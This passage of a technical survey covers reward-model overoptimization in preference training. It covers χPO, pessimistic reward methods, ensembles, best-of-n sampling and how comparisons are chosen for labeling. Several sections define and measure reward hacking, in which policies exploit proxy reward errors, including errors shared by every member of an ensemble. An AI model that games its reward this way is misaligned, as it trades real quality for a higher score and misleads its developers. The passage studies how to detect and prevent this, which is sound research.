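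Heavy tails therefore probably do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Independent, normally distributed errors do not explain it either, because they only slow improvement. If such errors vary as much as true quality does, half of any increase in the score is real. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. Suppose a reward model makes large random errors on mediocre responses and none on very good or very bad ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to mediocre responses. Gao and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that a feature such as length can correlate with quality in the training data but not outside it.

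### Errors in the labels

Gold-model experiments measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but they don't detect faults in those labels. One of Gao and colleagues' examples is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers and a sentence about potholes highest among 30,000. The gold model scored the potholes sentence higher than "A sponge". Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of one highly rated policy's stories began with the same line.

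Pessimism reduces errors from scarce data, which are likely where uncertainty is high, but it does not correct labels that consistently favor the wrong answer. Suppose an accurate answer has a reward of 0.7 and a polished but inaccurate one has a reward of 0.5, and people overrate the polished one by 0.4. After 100 comparisons, the estimated advantage of the polished answer is about 0.2 ± 0.2, so a pessimistic method might not favor it. After 10,000, the estimate is about 0.2 ± 0.02, and even a pessimistic method favors the polished answer.

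Random label errors are less harmful because they average out. When Aouad and colleagues sampled labels from the Bradley–Terry model, about a third differed from the gold model's ranking, but the highest gold score still grew at roughly the predicted rate as they added comparisons.

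## Chi-squared regularization as a form of pessimism

The KL penalty allows overoptimization because it is too small for large increases in a response's probability. Huang and colleagues propose chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which adds a stronger penalty to DPO by changing one function in its loss. The penalty makes χPO pessimistic, although the method never estimates how uncertain a reward is.

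### What the divergence measures

Write z for the ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). The chi-squared divergence of a policy from the reference policy is

D(π) = ½ · E[(z − 1)²] for y drawn from π_ref.

The average of z over reference responses is 1, so expanding the square gives D(π) = ½(C(π) − 1), where C(π) is the coverage coefficient from the previous section. Penalizing the chi-squared divergence therefore penalizes poor coverage.

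Writing C(π) as a sum of π²/π_ref over all responses shows its link to uncertainty most clearly. If the reference policy generated the responses in N comparisons, a given response appears about 2N · π_ref times. A response that appears once therefore contributes 1,000 times as much to the sum as one that appears 1,000 times, if the new policy gives both the same probability.

The previous section used C(π) to limit the average reward error under a new policy. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so Huang and colleagues prove a lemma of the same kind for differences. Let ε be the root-mean-square error in the estimated difference between two reference responses. If one response comes from a new policy π and the other from the reference policy, then

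average error under π ≤ ε · √C(π) = ε · √(1 + 2D(π)).

The chi-squared divergence thus limits how much accuracy the reward estimate can lose when the policy changes. If D(π) is 4, the average error is at most three times ε.

### From log z to z + log z

DPO works because the optimal policy reveals the reward, and the same trick works for many other penalties. Suppose the penalty is β · E[f(z)], averaged over reference responses. Giving a response slightly more probability earns r(x, y) per unit and costs β · f′(z) per unit. At the optimum, no shift of probability from one response to another can help, so the difference between the two must be the same for every response to a prompt:

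r(x, y) = β · f′(z) + c(x).

The constant c(x) cancels in comparisons. For the KL penalty, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1, which gives DPO.

With the chi-squared penalty, where f(z) = ½(z − 1)² and f′(z) = z − 1, the reward cannot always be recovered from the best policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. Their ratios of policy probability to reference probability must add up to 2, so they can differ by at most 2. At β = 0.1, the best policy therefore drops the worse response completely once the rewards differ by 0.2 or more, and reward differences of 0.3 and 3 lead to the same policy.

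χPO solves this by keeping a KL part. Log z falls without limit as z approaches zero, so the optimal policy never drops a response completely. Adding the two penalties gives f′(z) = z + log z. With φ(z) = z + log z, and z_w and z_l for the ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, the χPO loss for one comparison is

−log σ(clip[β · φ(z_w) − β · φ(z_l)]).

The KL part can be made much smaller without weakening the theoretical guarantee, as long as its weight is positive.

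The new function treats increases and decreases in probability very differently. With β = 0.05 and a response that starts at its reference probability, lowering the log-probability by 5 changes the implicit reward by −0.25 in DPO and about −0.30 in χPO. Raising it by 5 adds 0.25 in DPO but about 7.6 in χPO. A small increase in probability is therefore enough to give a response a much higher implicit reward in χPO.

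Long texts can have enormous probability ratios, which would make the predicted difference in reward enormous too. The clip function therefore limits this difference to between −2R and 2R, where R is the range of the true rewards. The true difference never exceeds R, so the limit does not exclude it.

The same formula also limits how large the ratio z can be. Probabilities sum to one, so at least one response has a ratio of at most 1, and its φ(z) is therefore at most 1. No other response's reward is higher by more than R, so φ(z) is at most 1 + R/β for every response. When z is above 1, log z is positive, so z must be below 1 + R/β. With the KL penalty alone, the same argument only limits log z to R/β, so z can reach exp(R/β).

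In the earlier example, the reference policy gives a response once in 1,000 times and the reward model overrates it by 0.7. At β = 0.1, the response's share rises to 52% under the KL penalty but only to 0.6% under the combined penalty, which gives a coverage coefficient of 1.03 instead of 274. However, the combined penalty would also limit the share to 0.6% if the response really were better by 0.7.

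### The sample bound

Huang and colleagues compare the average true reward of χPO's policy with that of any other policy. Let C be the other policy's coverage coefficient. With high probability and a suitable β, χPO falls short of it by at most an amount of order

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log|Π| / N),

where |Π| is the number of policies that training could return and V is the largest difference in implicit reward that any of them assigns to two responses. This is a single-policy guarantee, so poor coverage of other policies does not weaken it.

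The result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy, and that the candidate policies include the best one under the combined penalty. The factor e^(2R), which also appears in XPO's bound, makes the guarantee weak when the range of rewards is large.

The proof starts from the fact that χPO's policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, after subtracting the penalty. Its penalized score is therefore at least as high as that of the comparison policy. Measured relative to the reference policy, its true reward can then be lower for only two reasons:

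- **Bias:** the penalized score may understate the comparison policy. The penalty lowers that policy's score by an amount of order βC, and errors in the reward estimate by at most ε√C.
- **Overoptimization:** the penalized score may overstate χPO's own policy. By the lemma, reward errors add at most ε√(1 + 2D), while the penalty subtracts at least βD. The result never exceeds ε + ε²/(2β), however large D becomes.

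The overoptimization step is where the KL penalty fails, because the possible error can grow much faster than the penalty.

Ignoring constants, β trades off a bias of βC against an overoptimization error of ε²/β. Suppose ε is 0.1 and C is 2. At β = 0.01, the bias is 0.02 and the overoptimization error is 1. At β = 0.5, these values are reversed, and at β = 0.07, both are about 0.14. The best β depends on the coverage of the policy that training should match, which is usually unknown. Without that information, the number of comparisons needed grows with C² instead of C, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to find the best β from the data.

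### The four-response example

The previous section described a problem with four answers in which DPO fails. With 10 comparisons, there is a 12% chance that neither of the two rare answers appears in the data. Training may then pick a reward function that swaps their values. The table shows the policies that result at β = 0.2:

| Answer | Reference policy | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
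|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 43.6% | 69.6% |
| Rare, good | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Rare, bad | 5% | 0 | 1 | 53.1% | 15.5% |
| Common, bad | 40% | 0 | 0 | 2.9% | 13.2% |

The DPO column comes from multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β). For χPO, the ratios must satisfy φ(z) = r/β + c, where c makes the probabilities sum to one. This gives c = −0.776 and ratios of 1.39 for the familiar answer, 3.09 for the rare, bad one and 0.33 for the others.

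Always giving the familiar answer would earn 0.5. DPO earns 0.22, a shortfall of 0.28, and χPO earns 0.36, a shortfall of 0.14. DPO therefore does worse than the reference policy, which earns 0.30, while χPO does better despite the mistaken reward.

DPO also lowers the probability of both answers in the data, the familiar one and the common, bad one. Researchers have often seen DPO make chosen and rejected responses less likely at the same time in practice. In this example, the cause is a false extrapolation to answers nobody compared. χPO instead raises the probability of the familiar answer.

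Part of the difference arises because χPO's penalty is stronger than DPO's at the same β. With the mistaken reward, DPO's smallest shortfall is 0.16, at β = 0.56, and χPO's is 0.13, at about β = 0.14. The stronger penalty would have been a disadvantage if the fitted reward had been correct, since at β = 0.2 DPO would have earned 0.75 and χPO only 0.50.

χPO's advantage is larger when the rare answers are rarer. In the version with 1,000 comparisons, DPO earned 0.02 at β = 0.05, while χPO would give the bad rare answer 0.5% of the time and earn almost 0.50.

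In a more elaborate version, Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall can shrink as slowly as 1/log N for any value of β, even with an added imitation term. The shortfall of χPO shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. At these rates, halving the shortfall that remains after 1,000 comparisons takes a total of a million comparisons with DPO and 4,000 with χPO.

### Experiments on summarization

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the TL;DR summarization task with a Pythia model of one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often the summaries beat a baseline. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard errors:

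| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

χPO tolerates long training and a small β far better. DPO was at its best after about half a pass and then declined, while χPO kept improving for longer. But the best results of the two methods in the table differ by only 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. The evidence therefore supports χPO as protection against bad settings more than as a way to get a better model from good ones.

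χPO also stayed much closer to the reference policy at the same β, so the rows do not compare penalties of equal strength. Nor did it prevent all deterioration, since its win rate fell by 8.5 points between one and four passes at β = 0.05. It held up better at β = 0.005, although the theory predicts more overoptimization with a smaller β.

### When the reference policy did not write the data

The ratio π/π_ref indicates missing data only if the reference policy wrote the responses that people compared. But developers often use responses written by other models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) shows how χPO can fail in this case.

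Their example has three answers, with average rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1. The best answer makes up 93% of the responses in the data, but the reference policy gives it only 0.025% of the time. The policy almost always gives the third answer, which makes up 3% of the data. χPO treats the best answer as highly uncertain because it is rare under the reference policy, although the data contain more information about it than about any other answer.

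Barla and colleagues used β = 0.001, and the limit on z then lets the best answer's probability rise by a factor of at most 501. Even if this answer were known to be better by exactly 0.5, the optimal policy would give it only about 12% of the time. When they used the source of the data as the reference policy, χPO worked well and beat DPO.

They also compared χPO with their own method, PEPO, which trains several policies on separate parts of the data and favors responses that all of them find likely. The training data came from UltraFeedback, whose responses many different models wrote. Against the starting model on AlpacaEval, with Llama-3-70B as the judge, the win rates were:

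| Starting model | χPO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 76.1% ± 1.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 87.2% ± 1.2 |

The gaps of 4 to 5 points are larger than the standard errors, but those errors reflect only the choice of prompts, and every experiment used a single random seed. Barla and colleagues tried several ensemble sizes for PEPO but took χPO's settings from the original paper. The results therefore suggest that the mismatch matters in practice, but they do not show how much of the gaps it explains.

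PEPO's guarantee does not depend on knowing where the data came from. But it treats every prompt and response as a separate entry in a finite table, which makes it useless for language because there are so many possible texts. χPO's guarantee covers policies that generalize between texts. Nobody has yet combined these two advantages in a method that, like DPO, needs no separate reward model.

### Preferences without a single reward

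Everything so far assumes that one reward explains all preferences, which rules out cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Without that assumption, there may be no response that people prefer to every other. A common substitute is the minimax winner, the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against other policies.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can then have a single-policy guarantee. They construct two problems that differ only in people's preferences. Each problem has a minimax winner, and the reference policy gives every one of that winner's responses at least half as often as the winner does. Yet for any algorithm and any amount of data, in at least one of the two problems, some rival policy beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average.

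For example, suppose the data contain only answers A and B, which people like equally. A third answer, C, always beats one of them but loses to the other in 75% of comparisons. Always giving the answer that usually beats C is a minimax winner, because neither of the other answers beats it more than half the time. But the data do not show whether that answer is A or B. A policy that gives A and B half the time each would lose to C in 62.5% of comparisons, and a policy that always gives C would lose 75% of the time to the answer that usually beats it. This cannot happen under the Bradley–Terry model, because if A and B tie, they have the same reward, and C must do equally well against both.

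An iterative version of χPO can still find an approximate minimax winner. It first fits a model of people's preferences and then improves the policy in rounds, each time against responses from the latest policy. Its guarantee requires that, whatever policy it learns, the reference policy covers some rival close to the strongest one. This requirement is stronger than covering the winner but weaker than covering every policy.

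### Best-of-n sampling

Pessimism can also help after training, when best-of-n sampling picks the response with the highest estimated reward. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze how far this choice falls short of a comparison policy with coverage coefficient C. Let ε now be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

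C/n + ε · √n.

More samples raise the chance that one of them is good, which shrinks C/n, but also the chance that one is badly overrated, which increases ε√n. If C is 2 and ε is 0.01, the sum is 0.23 for 10 samples, 0.11 for 50 and 1 for 10,000. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that in some problems, too many samples do make the results worse. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's shrinks as ε.

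Their alternative samples from the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. It needs no KL part, because nothing has to be inferred from the policy's probabilities. The weight of each response is

max{0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β},

with λ chosen so that the average weight is 1. Suppose five responses have estimated rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and β is 0.2. Then λ is 0.35, and the weights are 2.75, 1.25, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 55%, 25%, 15%, 5% and 0%, whereas best-of-n would always choose the top response.

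The full algorithm estimates λ from a batch of samples. It then uses rejection sampling, accepting each response with a probability proportional to its weight. Because the weights are bounded, this takes on the order of R/β samples, whereas a KL penalty would require on the order of exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 10 samples compared with about 22,000.

With a suitable β, this algorithm achieves the best possible rate. For any fixed β, its guarantee also holds for every sufficiently large n, so extra computation cannot push the result below the guaranteed level. Choosing the best β again requires knowing C and ε.

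Huang, Block and colleagues tested pessimistic sampling on problems with checkable answers from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. With the small model Phi-3-Mini and a budget of 8,192 samples, they used four reward models on each benchmark. Pessimistic sampling had the higher average accuracy in 8 of the 12 combinations, but most gaps were within the margin of error.

The clearest gain came on GSM8K with the smallest reward model. Compared with ordinary samples, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6%, while pessimistic sampling improved it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n gained slightly more, 13.1% against 12.4%. The setup favored pessimistic sampling, because it used the best β found for each task but a fixed n for best-of-n.

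Huang, Block and colleagues suspect that the tasks left little room for improvement. When answers are either right or wrong, their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already close to optimal. Scoring the quality of a proof as well as its final answer might show a larger difference.

### Reinforcement learning over many steps

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive the chi-squared penalty from a definition of reward hacking. They call a reward function a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive on the behavior of a base policy, which serves as the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy.

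They prove that, for any policy π that only does things the base policy sometimes does,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · (C(π) − 1))],

where both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in its standard deviations. If r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, a coverage coefficient of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5. With a coefficient of 5, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

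For an agent that takes many steps, C(π) must compare the two policies' occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. Comparing only the actions chosen in each situation can miss large changes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, insulin doses only slightly lower than the base policy's led over time to blood sugar levels far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

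Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of comparison with KL and chi-squared penalties. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, choices | Chi-squared, choices | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
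| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Toy grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same | same |

In the RLHF test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The chi-squared penalty scored 0.13 higher than the KL penalty, but this is weak evidence that it produces better language models, because the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. The chi-squared results were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07. In the diabetes simulation, what the penalty compared mattered far more than which divergence it used.

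The inequality holds whatever causes the proxy's errors, so it also covers systematic misjudgment. But the right penalty strength depends on r, the proxy's correlation with the true reward. If people consistently overrate polished but inaccurate answers, a proxy trained on their labels will agree well with further labels from the same people. An estimate of r based on those labels will then be too high, and the penalty too weak.

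## Imitation terms, reward ensembles and pessimistic reward models

The chi-squared penalty limits how far a response's probability can rise, however good the response looks. Other pessimistic methods instead lower the reward estimate where there is little evidence. They add an imitation term to DPO, penalize disagreement between several reward models, or train a single reward model to give low scores to responses it might overrate.

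### Training against the least favorable reward

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a contest between a policy and an adversary that chooses the reward function. For a given policy π, the adversary picks the reward function r that minimizes

η · {E[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)} + ℓ(r),

where y comes from π, y′ comes from a fixed baseline policy, and ℓ(r) is the average loss on the comparisons. The adversary wants the policy to look bad but pays for every comparison it fits poorly. A larger η lets it sacrifice more fit. The best policy is the one for which this minimum is highest.

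Solving the problem in this form requires a search over reward functions for every policy. Liu and colleagues therefore reverse the order. They first find the best policy for each reward function and then pick the reward function with the lowest total, as VPO does with its offline sign. The formula for the best policy then turns the objective into the loss of regularized preference optimization (RPO):

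(DPO loss) − η · β · E[log π(y′ | x)] for y′ drawn from the baseline policy.

This is SELM's loss with the sign of the extra term reversed. The baseline can be any source of responses that the data cover well. Liu and colleagues use the responses that people chose, so the extra term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on them.

Their example has three responses and a single comparison, in which a person preferred a to b:

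| Response | True reward | Reference policy | A possible DPO result | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 45% | 50% | 100% |
| b | 0.5 | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| c | 0 | 10% | 50% | 0% |

As in Song and colleagues' example, the data do not limit the probability of the missing response, so DPO can split probability between a and c in any way. The result shown earns 0.5, less than the reference policy's 0.675. The imitation term removes the ambiguity by raising the probability of a. Changing β in DPO would not remove it, because β affects the size of each update but not its direction.

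But RPO doesn't protect against a wrong label. With these rewards, people would prefer b over a in 38% of comparisons. A policy trained with RPO on such a label would always produce b and earn 0.5, which is also less than the reference policy earns.

Liu and colleagues compared RPO with DPO on two seven-billion-parameter models, with GPT-4 as the judge. RPO's answers beat DPO's in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so its standard error is about 4 points and neither result is clearly different from an even split. On AlpacaEval 2.0, RPO's length-corrected win rate was 2.1 points higher for the first model and 0.15 points higher for the second. RPO also kept the chosen responses more probable during training, but this is weak evidence of pessimism because the extra term trains the model on those responses.

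### The convexity condition

For the original order, in which the adversary responds to each policy, Liu and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√N. The guarantee carries over to RPO only if reversing the order leaves the answer unchanged. Their proof that it does requires a condition that holds when the class of reward functions is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear rewards form a convex class, but neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because a single network of that size may be unable to reproduce the average of two others.

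Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail without convexity. The four-answer problem from the previous section illustrates why. Suppose again that β is 0.2 and neither rare answer appears in the data. Training allows only two reward functions, the true one and a mistaken one that swaps the values of the rare answers. Both fit the data equally well.

| Answer | True reward | Best policy for the mistaken reward | Policy with the best worst case |
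|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 43.6% | 79.0% |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0.4% | 7.9% |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 53.1% | 7.9% |
| Common, bad | 0 | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Average true reward | | 0.22 | 0.47 |

The original order gives the last column. A policy that favors either rare answer does badly under one of the two reward functions, so the best policy treats the rare answers alike and relies mostly on the familiar one.

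If the order is reversed, the method must choose one reward function before it chooses a policy. The best attainable score is 0.53 under both reward functions, so pessimism gives no reason to prefer either. The imitation term does not help at any weight, because the best policies for the two reward functions give the familiar answer the same probability and also agree on the probability of the common, bad answer. RPO may therefore return the policy that earns 0.22.

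If the class also contained the average of the two reward functions, this average would assign both rare answers a reward of 0.5. The best attainable score under it would be only 0.41, so the method would select it. The last column shows the best policy for this average.

A real network can represent far more than two reward functions, and some may come close to such averages. The counterexample therefore shows that RPO's guarantee does not extend to language models, but not that RPO fails in practice.

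### Why optimism does not need convexity

Xie and colleagues proved their guarantee for XPO without a convexity condition, although XPO's extra term is the imitation term with the opposite sign. Huang and colleagues call this contrast surprising. It comes from the order of the two choices.

An optimistic method maximizes value over both policies and reward functions, so the order of the two steps does not matter. A pessimistic method maximizes over policies but minimizes over reward functions, and then the order can matter. For example, a two-by-two table with policies as rows and reward functions as columns might have 1s on one diagonal and 0s on the other. Every row has a minimum of 0, so the highest row minimum is 0. Every column has a maximum of 1, so the lowest column maximum is 1. RPO's theory needs the highest row minimum, but its loss computes the lowest column maximum.

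New labels would also soon expose the mistaken reward in the four-answer problem, because an online method that learned that reward would produce the bad rare answer about half the time.

### Penalizing disagreement between reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose five models give answer A scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, and answer B scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.6. The combined scores are:

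| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Lowest score | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The mean favors B because one model greatly overrates it. The other two rules are pessimistic and favor A.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human labelers and flipped 25% of its labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, neither pessimistic rule for combining the models' scores led to overoptimization, but taking the mean did when labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over single models by up to about 30% when labels were clean and 75% when they were noisy.

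Ensembles did not fully prevent overoptimization in reinforcement learning with PPO. The pessimistic rules still needed a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

Combining scores also requires a common scale. If one model scores every response to a prompt much lower than the others do, that model always gives the lowest score, and the ensemble gives no more protection than a single model. The offset can differ from prompt to prompt, so correcting each model's overall average does not solve this.

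### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement between reward models reveals an error only if the models make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 study by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports that, in that study, ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training, but policies could still exploit some errors that every member shared.

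Afrin and Shihab analyze the limits of ensembles mathematically. If each of J models has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

If the reward models in an ensemble have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five of them reduces the variance only as much as 1.7 independent models would, and no number of them can reduce it more than two independent models would.

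Selecting the highest-scoring response increases the error that remains after averaging the models' scores. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then, apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the highest-scoring of K responses is overrated on average by at most √(2v · log K), where v is the variance of the average error. With 1,000 responses, an error standard deviation of σ = 0.2 for each model and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between models' errors, this limit is 0.74 for one model, 0.58 for five and 0.53 for a hundred.

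The models' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If every model overrates polished answers by 0.4, the scores and the disagreement between models are the same as if polished answers really were better by 0.4. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks answers. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures with independent errors, because random errors in a single measure look just like an error shared by all the models.

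### Newer forms of ensemble pessimism

Hahami and colleagues replace the separate rules with a single formula based on a distribution of possible rewards for each response. One way to derive it is to let an adversary shift this distribution towards low rewards, with a KL penalty on the size of the shift. The resulting pessimistic reward is

−(1/k) · log E[exp(−k · r)],

where the average is over the distribution and k sets the degree of pessimism. As k approaches zero, the result approaches the mean. For small k, it is close to the mean minus k/2 times the variance, and for very large k, it approaches the lowest possible reward. In the example with five models, k = 10 gives A a reward of 0.68 and B a reward of 0.50.

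PEPO, the method that Barla and colleagues compared with χPO, applies the lowest-score rule to policies instead of reward models. Apart from a correction for each policy and prompt, it gives each response a weight equal to the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it. Suppose three policies give answers A, B and C these probabilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
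| Policy 2 | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| Policy 3 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Lowest | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| PEPO | 73% | 9% | 18% |

PEPO can sample an answer from one of the policies and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that answer, divided by the probability the sampled policy gives it. The acceptance rate here is 55%, the sum of the lowest probabilities over all answers. When the policies disagree strongly, this sum is small and sampling is slow, so Barla and colleagues also use an approximation that works one token at a time.

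Training and running several large models takes a lot of compute. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a penalty that needs only one reward model. It measures how far a response's internal features are from their average across the supervised fine-tuned model's responses, relative to their usual spread. If a feature averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a response with a value of 0.7 is five standard deviations away and receives a large penalty. This can catch an unfamiliar response that every member of an ensemble would overrate, but it penalizes an excellent unfamiliar response just as much.

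### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the pessimism part of the reward model itself. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

1. Sample 64 responses to a prompt and keep the one that the reward model scores highest.
2. Sample another response from the reference policy.
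3. Adjust the reward model to lower the score of the selected response relative to the reference response, while still fitting the human comparisons.

High scores are easy to lower unless the comparisons support them. Best-of-n sampling serves as the policy that the reward model is trained against. It adapts to every change in the reward model without training, which avoids the instability of training two models against each other.

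Xu and colleagues claim that a policy can then train against the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty. They tested this with one-billion-parameter models on TL;DR summarization. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the policy's summaries to human ones, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in parentheses:

| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
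| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

The result supports the claim for this task. The starting model's summaries won 25.6% of the time. Without a penalty, training with the ordinary reward model made the summaries far worse, while training with the pessimistic one gave the best result in the table.

PET's gain over ordinary PPO with a penalty was only 0.6 points, though judges preferred PET's summaries in 57.2% of direct comparisons. PET came close to a tie with DPO, winning 51.2% of direct comparisons, with a standard error of 1.2 points over two runs. RPO did worse than DPO in these tests, winning an average of 33.6% of comparisons with human summaries, compared with 37.5% for DPO.

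The KL penalty may still be needed in some settings, however. Coste and colleagues give the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.2 for n = 64. PET therefore corrected the reward model on responses that are fairly easy to sample from the starting model, but PPO then moved the policy to a divergence of 114. PET does not ensure that the reward model is pessimistic about responses that far from the starting model. Xu and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, and longer training could still lead the policy to responses that the reward model overrates.

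Their theorem does not settle this either, because it covers only best-of-n policies. Its proof also assumes that the final reward function is the least favorable one for the final policy. PET, like RPO, minimizes over reward functions after finding the best policy for each, so this assumption can fail without convexity. In the four-answer problem, best-of-64 sampling with the mistaken reward would pick the bad rare answer 96% of the time. The true reward function is far less favorable to that policy, but PET's minimization does not favor the true function over the mistaken one, because each reward function gives its own best-of-64 policy the same score.

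### Good responses that pessimism excludes

Every pessimistic method risks rejecting a good response because it is unfamiliar. Suppose a new answer has a true reward of 0.9, and the reward models' estimates are correct on average, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.2. All the models agree that a familiar answer has a reward of 0.7. The lowest of three estimates for the new answer averages 0.73, which is still above 0.7. The lowest of five averages 0.67 and the lowest of twenty averages 0.53, so larger ensembles usually reject the better answer. Barla and colleagues prove a related result for PEPO, whose best ensemble size is the smallest that guarantees pessimism.

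Combining several forms of pessimism can also lower quality. Xu and colleagues found that the pessimistic reward worked worse with a KL penalty than without one, although they tried only one penalty strength, and a weaker one might have done no harm. The unpenalized policy also shows that a model can move very far from its starting point and still write good summaries. χPO's penalty would rule out such a policy, since with a reward range of 1 and β = 0.1 it keeps every log-ratio, and therefore their average, the KL divergence, below about 2.4. But the policy was only about as good as DPO's, so excluding it would have lowered quality little here.

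Keeping a policy closer to the reference policy during offline training can lead to more reward hacking in later online training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports this result for reasoning models trained first with DPO and then online against an ensemble of three small reward models. During the online stage, the policy reached responses unlike those on which the reward models had trained.

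## Rules for choosing which comparisons people label

Optimism and pessimism determine how a policy treats uncertain responses. Asking people to compare responses reduces that uncertainty, but human labels are expensive. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, calculate that 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take about four years of full-time work. Asking fewer questions also gives people more time for each one. In an early project with 60,000 comparisons of summaries, the model learned only to copy an article's first sentences. Its developers suspected that labelers under time pressure had treated copying as a quick sign that a summary was accurate.

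Developers can choose the prompt, the two responses and the annotator, and can also decide not to request a label. In most methods, an acquisition rule scores a pool of candidate comparisons, and people label the ones with the highest scores. The model then trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats.

Few of these methods choose the annotator, although annotators differ in both price and reliability. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes a method that divides questions between good but expensive raters and cheaper, weaker ones, though for testing models rather than training them. Differences in reliability can be large. To choose an AI labeler, *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) had two models judge the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer both times for more than 90% of the pairs, but GPT-3.5 did so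 for only about 60%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

### Why a 50:50 prediction can be a poor query
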